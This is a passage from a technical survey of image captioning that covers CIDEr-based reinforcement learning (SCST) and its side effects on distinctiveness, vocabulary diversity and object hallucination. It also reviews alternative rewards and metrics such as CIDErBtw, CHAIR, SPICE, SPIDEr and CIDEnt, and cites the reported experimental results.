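Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 4 lowered the best result to 113.7. On the Karpathy test images, R@1 rose from 27.5 to 33.0, and the share of captions that occur only once in the output rose from 61.6 to 72.3 per cent. However, Liu and colleagues measured recall with the same retrieval model that supplied the reward and used no human judges, so the recall gain is weaker evidence than Luo's test with people.

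### Giving more weight to specific references

Wang and colleagues objected to retrieval rewards because weighting them too heavily makes models repeat distinctive words, as in the sunset caption. Their alternative keeps the reference captions as the target but doesn't treat them equally, because some are more specific and a model could learn more from those.

To find them, Wang's group needed a measure of how generic a caption is. For each image they used a retrieval model to find five similar images, then computed the average CIDEr similarity between the caption and the human captions for those other images:

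$$\text{CIDErBtw}(c) = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \text{CIDEr}(c, h),$$

where $H$ is the set of all 25 human captions for the similar images and $\text{CIDEr}(c, h)$ is the CIDEr similarity of two captions. The name stands for "between-set CIDEr". A low value means that the caption has little in common with the captions of similar images. Unlike retrieval, the score is quick to compute, but it is no use alone, because a caption about a giraffe would get an excellent score for a picture of a living room.

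The weight of the $i$-th reference, with CIDErBtw value $v_i$, is

$$w_i = \lambda_w - \alpha_w \frac{v_i}{\max_i v_i},$$

with $\lambda_w = 1.5$ and $\alpha_w$ between 0.25 and 1.25. One of their examples is a living room for which they print four human captions. "A living room with wooden floors and furniture" has a CIDErBtw of 73.0, and "The large room has a wooden table with chairs and a couch" has 40.2. With $\alpha_w = 1$, their weights are 0.50 and 0.95. Among the four captions, the more specific one now accounts for 32 per cent of the total weight instead of 25. That is a mild correction, and in the example of the spotted dog it would not be enough, since the one detailed reference would need more than half the total weight.

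The weights apply in both training stages. In cross-entropy training they multiply each reference's loss, and in the SCST stage they multiply each reference's share of the CIDEr reward. A stronger version also subtracts the generated caption's own CIDErBtw:

$$R(c) = \frac{w_1 \, \text{CIDEr}(c, c_1) + \dots + w_5 \, \text{CIDEr}(c, c_5)}{5} - 0.4 \, \text{CIDErBtw}(c),$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_5$ are the image's own references.

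For the Transformer, the results on the Karpathy test images were:

| Reward in the SCST stage | CIDEr | CIDErBtw (lower is more distinctive) | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIDEr | 125.1 | 86.7 | 23.4 |
| Reweighted references | 128.1 | 84.7 | 24.5 |
| Reweighted references, CIDErBtw subtracted | 127.8 | 82.7 | 26.5 |

CIDEr again rose along with distinctiveness. The other three models gained 0.3 to 1.1 points of CIDEr and 0.3 to 1.2 points of R@1 from reweighting. Honda's group later compared the method with ordinary SCST and found that the Transformer gained 0.5 points of CIDEr instead of 3, but about the same in R@1. *Compare and Reweight* therefore improves captions with little extra effort but does not solve the problem. *On Distinctive Image Captioning via Comparing and Reweighting* (2022) extends the method with several other ways to set the weights.

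In a user study of the reweighted models, twenty people used captions to pick the right image out of two similar ones. They succeeded 68.7 per cent of the time with UpDown's captions and 74.3 per cent after reweighting. For the Transformer, the rate rose from 75.2 to 79.6 per cent. When participants compared the two captions directly, they chose the reweighted model's caption as more distinctive about 70 per cent of the time and as more accurate about 60 per cent of the time. The added detail also introduced some new mistakes, such as a caption that wrongly placed a train under a bridge.

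### What a more specific caption costs in CIDEr

The rewards from 2018 and 2020 were weak enough that CIDEr scores did not fall. In *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions*, Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023) pushed much further toward specific captions and measured the drop in CIDEr. They trained their model with cross-entropy, not on CIDEr, so their results show how the metric treats specific captions, independent of the quirks of SCST.

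They borrowed a technique called classifier-free guidance from image generators. During the last stage of training, the model gets no image information half of the time, so it learns the probability $p(x)$ of a caption in general as well as its probability $p(x \mid y)$ given the image $y$. At decoding time it favors captions with a high value of

$$p(x)\left(\frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}\right)^{\gamma},$$

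where $\gamma$ is the guidance scale. At $\gamma = 1$ this is the ordinary probability. Larger values favor words that the image makes much more likely than they would otherwise be.

One of the group's photographs shows a station wagon, which the unguided model captioned as a "car". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model gives "car" a probability of 0.6 with the image and 0.06 without it, and "station" 0.2 with the image and 0.001 without it. At $\gamma = 1$, "car" scores higher, with 0.6 against 0.2. At $\gamma = 2$, "car" scores $0.06 \times 10^2 = 6$ and "station" scores $0.001 \times 200^2 = 40$, so the more specific word scores higher.

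Kornblith and colleagues scored the same model on the Karpathy test images at several settings. The recall figures come from CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

| Guidance scale | CIDEr | R@1 | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (none) | 126.1 | 26.5 | 9.6 |
| 1.2 | 124.1 | 31.3 | 9.6 |
| 1.5 | 113.2 | 36.6 | 9.4 |
| 2.0 | 78.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 |
| 3.0 | 41.7 | 49.4 | 10.7 |

Up to a guidance scale of 2, the captions did not get longer, so they became more specific by using different words rather than more words. The first few points of recall lower the reference-based score only slightly, but further gains lower it steeply. Some of the drop comes from good details that the references lack, but strong guidance also damages the grammar. At a scale of 3, the captions contained repetitions like "woody woody" and invented words like "dingroomy", which any sensible metric should penalize.

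Guiding the model with a separate language model, given ten descriptive captions as examples, produced a slightly better trade-off between CIDEr and recall. It reached a CIDEr score of 114.4 with an R@1 of 39.6, while classifier-free guidance scored 109.3 at a similar R@1 of 39.0.

Specific words are also easier to get wrong. On 8,580 photographs of dogs from 120 breeds, only 1.9 per cent of the unguided captions named a breed, and 42.4 per cent did at a guidance scale of 2. The named breed was correct about 60 per cent of the time in both cases. Guidance therefore raised the share of captions with the right breed from about 1 to 25 per cent, and the share with a wrong breed from under 1 to about 18 per cent. A caption that just says "dog" avoids naming the wrong breed and usually matches the references better.

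Guided and unguided captions differed much less in human judgments than in CIDEr scores. Kornblith's group asked people whether unguided captions or captions generated at a guidance scale of 2, which score 47 CIDEr points lower, were better and which were more descriptive. When people answered both questions in one survey, 50.5 per cent of the answers rated the unguided caption better and 46.6 per cent the guided one, while 52.7 per cent rated the guided caption more descriptive and 45.8 per cent the unguided one. When the group asked the questions in separate surveys, it found no statistically significant difference on either.

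## Fewer words and less variety

CIDEr training lowers the probability of most words, so captions may lose specific terms such as "station wagon". After this training, models use fewer different words across a test set, and several captions sampled for the same picture are often nearly identical. This is partly because CIDEr favors typical wording, but the training objective would reduce variety under almost any metric.

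### Why expected reward favors a single caption

Suppose a model can produce only three captions for a picture. People write caption A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. The captions' CIDEr scores are 1.20, 1.10 and 0.90, respectively. The table compares three ways to divide the model's probability among them.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Average CIDEr score | Cross-entropy loss |
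|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 (as people write) | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.196 | 2.31 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.20 | infinite |

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the human proportions, and it grows without limit as the probability of a caption that people do write approaches zero. The average score is instead highest when all the probability is on A, because each 0.01 moved from B to A adds 0.001 to the average, however much has already moved. Putting everything on A would still be best if B scored 1.199.

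The gradient shows how training gets there. If the model computes one raw number per caption and turns the three numbers into probabilities, the expected push on each number is

$$p_i \,(r_i - J),$$

where $p_i$ is the caption's probability, $r_i$ its score and $J$ the current average score. Starting from the human proportions, the push is +0.045 for A, −0.003 for B and −0.042 for C. B is a good caption, but it loses probability because it scores slightly below the average. With SCST's greedy baseline, a sample of A has zero weight once A is the greedy caption, while B gets −0.10 and C gets −0.30. The updates stop only when the model no longer samples B or C.

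Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, is a standard measure of the spread. It is 1.03 for the human proportions and 0 when one caption has all the probability. Adding a multiple of the entropy to the reward would preserve some variety. With a multiple of 0.1, for instance, the optimal probabilities for the three captions are 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 per cent. Rennie and colleagues' objective for SCST is the expected score, with no entropy term.

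Real models stay far from the extreme because they use the same parameters for more than 100,000 training images and train for a limited time.

### Signs in the SCST results

Rennie's group plotted the entropy of their models' next-word probabilities during training. But the plot compares SCST with training that uses a learned baseline, and both methods optimize CIDEr, so it doesn't show how far entropy fell from its level under cross-entropy training.

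Beam search improves on greedy decoding when a good caption starts with a word that isn't the most probable one. If one continuation dominates at every step, the two methods usually find the same caption. For Att2all, beam search raised CIDEr from 97.9 to 99.4 before SCST, but only from 113.7 to 114.0 afterwards. Across the four models tested, the gain was 1.5 to 3.1 points before SCST and 0 to 0.3 after it.

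Training on expected reward in general seems to explain why beam search adds so little. The greedy baseline trains the model specifically for greedy decoding, but beam search also added only 0.3 points to Att2all models trained with no baseline and 0.1 to those with a learned one.

The probabilities of individual captions also rose sharply. For the photograph of a boat in a street, the words of the best caption had an average log-probability of −1.23 with the cross-entropy ensemble and −0.19 with the SCST ensemble. These correspond to typical word probabilities of 0.29 and 0.82. Both captions have eleven words, so the whole caption has a probability of about one in 800,000 with the cross-entropy ensemble and about one in eight with the SCST ensemble.

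Rennie and colleagues describe their SCST attention models as more accurate and more confident, but the confidence did not depend on the accuracy. The SCST version of the simplest model mistakenly gave the same boat a caption about a statue of a man on a bike, with a typical word probability of 0.69.

### Measuring variety

Some measures use one caption per image across a whole test set. They include the vocabulary size (the number of different words in all the captions), the number of distinct captions, and the share of captions that don't occur in the training data, which Guo's group reported for its restricted models.

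Other measures need several captions for the same image. The simplest, Div-1 and Div-2, divide the number of different words and word pairs, respectively, by the total number of words. Another, mBLEU, computes the BLEU score of each caption against the others in the set, so a lower value means more variety. *Describing like Humans* (Wang and Chan, 2019) points out a weakness of mBLEU. The set "zebras grazing grass", "grazing grass", "zebras grazing" scores 1.0, the same as three copies of "zebras grazing", because every word and word pair in each caption also occurs in another caption in the set.

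Their alternative, Self-CIDEr, compares the captions in pairs. For $m$ captions, it fills an $m \times m$ table with the CIDEr similarity of every pair and computes the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, which show roughly how many separate things the captions talk about. The score is

$$\text{Self-CIDEr} = -\log_m \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sqrt{\lambda_i}}.$$

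For two captions with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $1 + s$ and $1 - s$. The fraction is 1 and the score is 0 if the captions are identical, while captions that share nothing have a fraction of a half and a score of 1. A similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 0.66.

To check Self-CIDEr, Wang and Chan asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate the variety of nine sets of captions for each of 100 images. Self-CIDEr had a moderate correlation of 0.62 with the ratings, only slightly higher than the 0.59 for a version of mBLEU, an older measure.

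### Ten captions for each image

Wang and Chan had existing models generate ten captions for each of the 5,000 Karpathy test images, then applied these measures to the captions. For a picture of a rainy street, all ten samples from the CIDEr-trained Att2in were "a group of people walking in the rain with umbrellas". Their average CIDEr score was 147.7, and their Self-CIDEr was 0. The five human captions for the picture had a Self-CIDEr of 0.97, and three of them mentioned a man looking out of a doorway or window. For a picture of a skateboarder, six of the model's ten samples were "a person is doing a trick on a skateboard", and the other four were the same except for "man" in place of "person".

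The vocabulary was also much smaller after CIDEr training. Human captions used the most distinct words, even though there were only 25,000 human captions and 50,000 from each model. Adding a retrieval term to the reward brought back some of the lost words.

Sampling from a cross-entropy model had the opposite problem. For a picture of a woman playing a video game, the model's ten captions included "a beautiful about a pose while holding a video game", yet their Self-CIDEr was 0.905, higher than the 0.854 of the human captions. Diversity scores count nonsense as variety, so they are only meaningful alongside a measure of accuracy.

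### Why rare words disappear

When a captioning model is optimized for CIDEr, rare words are the first to disappear from its captions. Honda and colleagues explain this with two earlier findings about text generation. Models trained with cross-entropy already give too much probability to words that are frequent in the training data. Reinforcement learning then rewards only what the model samples, which is mostly those frequent words, so they become even more probable.

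The formula for the expected push leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that a fourth caption in the earlier example contains the word "docked", scores 1.50 and has a probability of 0.001. It is the best caption of the four, but its push is only $0.001 \times (1.50 - 1.11) = 0.0004$, about a hundredth of the push on A. As A gains probability, the rare caption becomes even less likely. With one sample per image per epoch, the model has about a 2.5 per cent chance of sampling it at all in 25 epochs.

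To test the explanation, Honda and colleagues sampled five captions for each training image. Captions from the CIDEr-trained Transformer were more concentrated on the most frequent words than those from the cross-entropy model or from people. Word counts for the 5,000 test images, with one caption each, show the same pattern. The models could choose from 9,487 words.

| Model | Different words, cross-entropy | Different words, CIDEr training | Distinct captions, cross-entropy | Distinct captions, CIDEr training |
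|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2in | 689 | 445 | 2,845 | 2,524 |
| UpDown | 878 | 577 | 3,126 | 3,103 |
| Transformer | 935 | 753 | 3,599 | 3,433 |

CIDEr training shrank the vocabulary by about a third for the two older models and a fifth for the Transformer. The number of distinct captions fell by at most 11 per cent, so the models were mostly recombining fewer words into nearly as many distinct captions. The cross-entropy models already used less than a tenth of the available words, so CIDEr training made an existing fault worse.

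### Retraining the last layer

If a CIDEr-trained model has stopped using rare words but can still recognize what is in the picture, retraining a small part of it might be enough to bring those words back. Honda and colleagues froze the whole model except its last layer, which turns the decoder's internal state into a score for each word. They retrained that layer on human captions with cross-entropy for one epoch. This took about seven minutes for the Transformer, whose CIDEr training had taken 81 hours.

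A second version concentrates on the words that CIDEr training had suppressed. It multiplies the probability the model gives each word by the probability a frozen copy of the CIDEr-trained model gives it, rescales the products to add up to 1, and computes the loss from them. When the copy already gives a high probability to the next word in the human-written caption, the loss is close to zero and the layer hardly changes, but the loss is large when the copy gives that word a low probability.

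The table shows the Transformer's results on the Karpathy test images. R@1 again measures distinctiveness by retrieval. The third row is for a model trained on a mixture of both objectives.

| Training | Different words | Distinct captions | CIDEr | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 935 | 3,599 | 112.2 | 26.5 |
| CIDEr | 753 | 3,433 | 127.7 | 26.6 |
| CIDEr mixed with cross-entropy | 1,083 | 3,491 | 123.8 | 27.3 |
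| CIDEr, last layer retrained | 1,458 | 3,959 | 118.7 | 30.6 |
| CIDEr, last layer retrained with weighting | 1,776 | 4,274 | 103.1 | 32.5 |

Simple retraining nearly doubled the vocabulary but lowered CIDEr by 9 points for the Transformer, 6.8 for UpDown and only 2.0 for Att2in. Honda's group chose the learning rate that gave the best recall, so one chosen for CIDEr might have lowered the scores less. The weighted version lowered the Transformer's score by almost 25 points, which put it below the model that had never trained on CIDEr.

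Much of the drop comes from words that happen to be missing from the references. For one picture, the CIDEr-trained model wrote "a dog laying on top of a couch", which scored 133.3. The weighted version wrote "a dog curled up asleep on a cushion" and scored 38.7, because none of the five references contained its new words. Honda and colleagues consider both captions correct.

Five Mechanical Turk workers also rated the captions for each of 50 images. On a five-point scale, the CIDEr-trained Transformer got 4.42 for correctness and 4.83 for fluency, and the weighted version got 4.45 and 4.84. The two models differed by 25 points in CIDEr but not visibly in correctness or fluency, though 50 images are too few to rule out a small difference.

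### Mixing the two losses

Training on both objectives at once is a more direct remedy, since the cross-entropy part penalizes a model for giving up on captions that people write. Wang and Chan trained Att2in on the cross-entropy loss together with the CIDEr reward multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. These are the results for ten captions of the woman playing a video game:

| Training | Average CIDEr | Self-CIDEr |
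|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 71.8 | 0.905 |
| $\lambda = 5$ | 94.4 | 0.808 |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 120.6 | 0.513 |
| $\lambda = 20$ | 148.4 | 0.306 |
| CIDEr only | 129.6 | 0.273 |

The high score at $\lambda = 20$ may be luck, since it comes from random samples for one picture. But the general trend was the same over the whole test set, and Wang and Chan preferred $\lambda = 5$ as the setting closest to human captions on both measures. Some captions at that setting still had errors, such as "a woman is standing his wooden in a living room".

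Mixing can have serious drawbacks for users who want one good caption. In the experiments by Honda and colleagues, it lowered the Transformer's CIDEr score by 3.9 points and raised its vocabulary by 44 per cent. For Att2in and UpDown, the weights that gave the best recall heavily favoured cross-entropy. UpDown lost 10.9 points, most of its gain from CIDEr training, and ended only 2.6 above the model trained on cross-entropy alone. Mixing also requires repeating the whole CIDEr stage, which took 101 hours for the Transformer.

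### Changing the sampling temperature

Changing the temperature changes the variety of the output without further training. The decoder divides its raw scores by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities, which is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T = 2$. The words' ranking by probability stays the same.

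Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*, asked whether a suitable decoding method could restore variety to the captions of a CIDEr-trained model. They generated five captions per image at many temperatures, using ordinary sampling, two kinds of sampling that exclude improbable words, and two kinds of beam search. Their main measure was AllSPICE, a version of SPICE that combines the objects, attributes and relations from all five captions before comparing them with the references. Adding something true can raise the score, adding something false lowers it, and repetition has no effect.

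Raising the temperature made the CIDEr-trained captions more varied, but in every setting the cross-entropy model had a better balance of variety and accuracy. Luo and Shakhnarovich suggest that CIDEr training concentrates nearly all the probability on a few words and leaves the rest poorly ranked, so a high temperature brings in bad words. This fits their finding that sampling only from the few most probable words helped the CIDEr-trained model, though not enough to match the cross-entropy model. Honda and colleagues got a similar result with nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least probable words and raised the CIDEr-trained Att2in's vocabulary only from 445 words to 475.

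Temperature works well on cross-entropy models. The next table gives results for a simple model without attention. SPICE is for the most probable of five samples, and vocabulary is counted over all the samples.

| Temperature | Vocabulary | Captions not in the training data | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1,219 | 58.3% | 18.7 |
| 0.5 | 1,683 | 75.6% | 18.3 |
| 0.8 | 3,206 | 94.4% | 16.6 |
| 1 | 4,875 | 98.7% | 14.4 |

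*Speaking the Same Language* (2017) used adversarial training, a more elaborate method, to make captions harder to tell from human ones. Its model had a vocabulary of 2,671 words and a SPICE score of 16.6. The ordinary model at a temperature of 0.8 got the same SPICE score with a larger vocabulary.

More variety comes with lower CIDEr scores here as well. Luo and Shakhnarovich recommend a temperature of 0.5 as a fast and competitive setting, and the five captions it produces for each image have an average CIDEr score of 94.1. The same cross-entropy model scores 110.9 when it generates one caption with beam search.

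Later work still treats accuracy and diversity as a trade-off. *Variational Transformer* (2022) proposes a single figure, the average of a model's percentage differences from human captions in accuracy and in diversity. A model whose CIDEr score is 40 per cent above the human level and whose diversity is 40 per cent below it would get zero, the same as human captions. This measure relies heavily on CIDEr, but a CIDEr score above the human level doesn't mean the captions are better than human ones.

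### What a user who sees one caption loses

Most uses of captioning need only one caption per picture, so it doesn't directly matter whether ten samples would be identical. Luo and Shakhnarovich trained four model designs with and without CIDEr optimization, and the optimized versions scored 10 to 17 CIDEr points higher on single captions.

The smaller vocabulary affects individual captions. Honda's Transformer wrote the same sentence for four photographs. The details that distinguished them included things that were "tied" or "docked", words the CIDEr-trained model never produced in the evaluation. The effect varies by model. Att2in's captions became less distinctive after CIDEr training, while the Transformer's recall rose only from 26.5 to 26.6, although it lost a fifth of its vocabulary.

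Retraining the Transformer's last layer raised recall to 30.6. Workers in Honda's study scored how much characteristic information a caption gave, with 3 meaning as much as the CIDEr-trained model's caption. The weighted version averaged 3.34, a modest improvement. Rare words aren't always more specific. The retrained model sometimes wrote "animal" where the CIDEr-trained one had written "sheep", and "furniture" for a couch, because the general word is rarer in COCO captions.

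The loss of variety matters more to someone who goes through many pictures, such as a blind person browsing a photo collection. The CIDEr-trained Att2in wrote only 2,524 different captions for 5,000 images, or about one for every two. The loss also matters more for systems that generate several captions and use another model to pick the best, since that step is useless when the captions are all the same.

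## Wrong content, and rewards that add a second measure

Some captions are complete and specific but name something that is not in the picture. They can still get a high CIDEr score, because most of their n-grams don't contain the wrong word and can match the reference captions.

If the reference is "two women in red coats are sitting on a bench", a caption with "chair" in place of "bench" loses only one n-gram of each length. A mistake in the middle, such as "hats" for "coats", lowers the score more because it also breaks two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams. The table compares these captions with one that leaves out the bench. The first column of scores weights all n-grams equally, and the second gives double weight to those that contain the noun in question. The scores include the length factor and ignore the end token.

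| Caption | Equal weights | Noun weighs double |
|---|---|---|
| "two women in red coats are sitting on a chair" | 0.880 | 0.649 |
| "two women in red hats are sitting on a bench" | 0.683 | 0.403 |
| "two women in red coats are sitting" | 0.706 | 0.606 |

A wrong noun at the end of a caption scores higher than no noun, unless the noun's n-grams weigh about two and a half times as much as the rest. The model will also sometimes guess the right noun, and the caption then scores 1. With CIDEr as the reward, ending on the object that usually goes with the scene therefore often has a higher expected reward than leaving the noun out.

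### Counting objects that are not there

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a caption that mentions an object not in the picture gets a higher CIDEr score than a correct one. The picture shows a woman on the phone, with no bench. "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scores 87, and "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scores 54.

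To measure the fault, they devised CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It looks for words that refer to any of COCO's 80 object categories, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if COCO's annotators outlined it in the image or if any of the reference captions mentions it. Both sources are necessary. People often leave objects out of their captions, while the outlines cover dining tables but not the coffee tables that people also call "table". CHAIR has two versions:

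$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

The bench caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is one third, and it counts as one faulty caption in $\text{CHAIR}_s$.

Rohrbach and colleagues applied CHAIR to five models, each trained both with cross-entropy alone and with SCST. The models captioned the Karpathy test images using beam search with a beam size of 5. LRCN is an older design without attention, and the last row is a version of UpDown that attends to regions proposed by an object detector.

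| Model | CIDEr, cross-entropy | CIDEr, SCST | Captions with a wrong object, cross-entropy | Captions with a wrong object, SCST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2in | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| UpDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| UpDown with detected regions | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

SCST raised CIDEr for all five models and increased hallucination in the three with attention. The effect was clearest in UpDown, which gained almost ten points of CIDEr while its rate of wrong objects rose by more than half. Its SPICE and METEOR scores also rose, so the usual check against other metrics would not have revealed the problem. Part of the increase in hallucination comes from decoding. With greedy decoding, the SCST version of Att2in hallucinated in 10.8 per cent of captions, the same rate as the cross-entropy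 version with beam search.

The errors tend to occur where the bench example suggests they would. On average, hallucinated objects appeared at the sixth word of a nine-word caption. Nearly all the models hallucinated a dining table more than any other object, often after "sitting" or "top". In a separate comparison of stripped-down versions of UpDown, those that hallucinated more also made mistakes closer to the predictions of a language model that never received the image.

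Rohrbach's group tested how such errors affect the metrics by blocking UpDown from naming any object absent from the image. For one picture, the ordinary model wrote "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room", although there was no cat. The restricted model wrote "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it". CIDEr fell from 69.7 to 52.5, while SPICE rose from 12.1 to 23.5. Across whole test sets, the difference between the two metrics is small. Depending on the model, the correlation between a caption's score and the absence of hallucination was 0.19 to 0.26 for CIDEr and 0.22 to 0.32 for SPICE.

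A model that hallucinates less can have a lower CIDEr score. The adversarially trained model from *Speaking the Same Language* named a wrong object in 8.2 per cent of its captions, compared with 10.7 per cent for its cross-entropy counterpart, but its CIDEr score was 21 points lower. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that wrong objects make it easy for the adversary to recognise machine-written captions.

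CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object and ignores wrong actions, colors and numbers. A model can also lower its CHAIR rate by mentioning fewer objects, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports the rate together with recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. Researchers still use CHAIR, though now mostly for longer texts. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it to the detailed descriptions that vision-language models write on request.

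### What SPICE counts

CHAIR measures the fault after training. Researchers tried to prevent it during training by adding a second measure to the CIDEr reward, and SPICE was the first candidate.

Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) point out in *SPICE* that two captions can share many n-grams yet describe quite different pictures. Their example captions, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field", share five consecutive words. SPICE instead breaks each caption down into the claims it makes. A parser analyzes the sentence's grammar, and a set of rules converts the result into tuples for objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The girl caption contains six claims: there is a girl, she is young, she is standing, there is a court, it is a tennis court, and the girl is on top of it.

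The reference side combines the tuples from all the reference captions. If $T(c)$ is the set of tuples from the caption and $T(S)$ the combined set from the references, with synonyms counting as matches, then

$$P = \frac{|T(c) \cap T(S)|}{|T(c)|}, \qquad R = \frac{|T(c) \cap T(S)|}{|T(S)|}, \qquad \text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

$P$ is the share of the caption's claims that the references support, and $R$ is the share of the references' claims that the caption covers.

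A wrong object lowers a SPICE score far more than a CIDEr score, because every tuple that contains it fails, with no partial credit. Suppose the girl caption is the only reference and a model writes "a young girl standing on top of a bench". Three of its five tuples are correct, so $P = 0.6$, $R = 0.5$ and the score is 0.55. The caption "a young girl standing" has three tuples, all correct, and scores 0.67. SPICE therefore scores a caption higher for omitting an object than for getting it wrong, whereas CIDEr did the reverse in the bench example.

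SPICE was also attractive because it ranked whole systems much as people did. Across the 2015 COCO challenge entries and a set of human captions, its correlation with human judgement was 0.88, compared with 0.43 for CIDEr. For single captions, the two metrics' correlations were almost the same.

SPICE does not measure fluency and depends on captions being well formed. In a short section on gaming the metric, Anderson and colleagues warned that a system could score well by listing objects, attributes and relations with no regard for grammar. They suggested adding a measure of fluency where captions are not well formed.

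### SPIDEr

In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2017), a different group from the one behind *Show, Tell and Discriminate*, trained a model with SPICE as the only reward and saw the problem the warning described. For a photograph of a fire engine, the model's caption began "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street", mentioned a bus three more times, and stopped only at the 30-word limit.

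This lowers the score very little because $T(c)$ is a set, so a second "bus on the street" yields a tuple that is already there and leaves $P$ unchanged. Five references together contain many tuples, which keeps $R$ low for a short caption, and each added phrase may match another one. SPICE has no length penalty to offset that gain.

Liu and colleagues then put CIDEr back, because its n-grams reward normal word order. They called the sum SPIDEr:

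$$\text{SPIDEr}(c) = \text{SPICE}(c) + \text{CIDEr}(c).$$

Although SPICE and CIDEr have equal weights, CIDEr still accounts for most of the variation in the reward. SPICE scores on COCO are around 0.2 and CIDEr scores around 1, and the differences between models are in roughly the same proportion. The group reported that giving SPICE more weight would raise the SPICE score slightly and lower the other metrics.

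Their training method estimates each word's credit separately from random completions of the caption, as in the later work by Gao's group, and uses a learned baseline like MIXER's. It took about twice as long as cross-entropy training but was much more stable than their own version of MIXER, which needed ten attempts with different settings to get its best result.

The group trained a simple attention-free captioning model on several rewards and scored the results on the COCO server. The CIDEr score was 94.7 with cross-entropy training, 99.5 with CIDEr alone as the reward, 100.0 with SPIDEr, and 101.3 with a weighted sum of BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr.

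Three people then rated each caption for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent, with the final rating decided by majority vote. A caption was bad if it missed the main content of the picture or contained obvious hallucinations. The raters judged 38 per cent of the cross-entropy captions and 87 per cent of a sample of human captions to be better than bad. The model trained on the weighted sum beat the cross-entropy model (p = 0.003), and the SPIDEr model beat the weighted-sum model by 4 per cent (p = 0.014) despite scoring lower on the COCO metrics.

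That is decent evidence that metric scores and human judgments can rank models differently. It is weak evidence that the SPICE term improved the captions, because the raters never judged the model trained on CIDEr alone. That model's CIDEr score was within half a point of the SPIDEr model's, and people might have liked its captions just as well. The weighted sum also included BLEU and ROUGE, which could have made its captions worse even if SPICE made no difference.

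Adding SPICE had practical drawbacks. SPICE depends on a parser, and a parsing error can give a correct caption a very bad score. *Video Description* (2018), a survey of video captioning, gives the example of "white dog swimming through river", where the parser might take "swimming" for an object and "dog" for an attribute. SPICE is also slow to compute. *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) found that CIDEr and SPIDEr were the two best rewards overall, but that training with SPIDEr took longer. SPIDEr remained in use longer as an evaluation score for audio captioning than as a reward for image captioning.

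### CIDEnt

Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, kept CIDEr as the main reward and used entailment as a check. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A man is playing basketball" entails "a man is playing a sport" but not "a man is playing football", though the basketball and football sentences differ by only one word.

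They worked on video captioning, where the datasets have 20 or 40 human captions for each video. During CIDEr training, they found sampled captions that scored high but had plainly wrong content. The last column of the table gives a separate classifier's probability that the human caption entails the sampled one.

| What the human caption describes | Sampled caption | CIDEr | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
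| Two people swimming | "a man and a whale are swimming in a pool" | 192.5 | 0.02 |
| Someone buttering a pan | "puppies is melting butter on the pan" | 140.5 | 0.07 |
| Dog jumping in snow | "a dog is jumping in cucumbers" | 126.2 | 0.03 |
| Monkey pulling a dog's tail | "a monkey pulls a woman" | 116.4 | 0.04 |

The new reward, CIDEnt, subtracts a fixed penalty when entailment is unlikely:

$$\text{CIDEnt} = \begin{cases} \text{CIDEr} - \lambda & \text{if } \text{Ent} < \beta \\ \text{CIDEr} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

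Ent is the highest entailment probability over all the human captions for the video. The threshold $\beta$ was 0.33, and $\lambda$ was roughly the CIDEr score of the cross-entropy model, 0.45 on MSR-VTT, a set of 10,000 videos. The classifier was trained on a large collection of sentence pairs about pictures and was right about entailment 92 per cent of the time on captions. Pasunuru and Bansal also kept a share of the cross-entropy loss throughout training to protect fluency.

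Even after the 45-point penalty, the whale caption would score 147.5, about three times the average on MSR-VTT. Training would probably still reinforce it, though less strongly.

| Training (MSR-VTT) | BLEU-4 | CIDEr-D | CIDEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.6 | 44.6 | 34.4 |
| CIDEr reward | 39.1 | 51.0 | 37.4 |
| CIDEnt reward | 40.5 | 51.7 | 44.0 |

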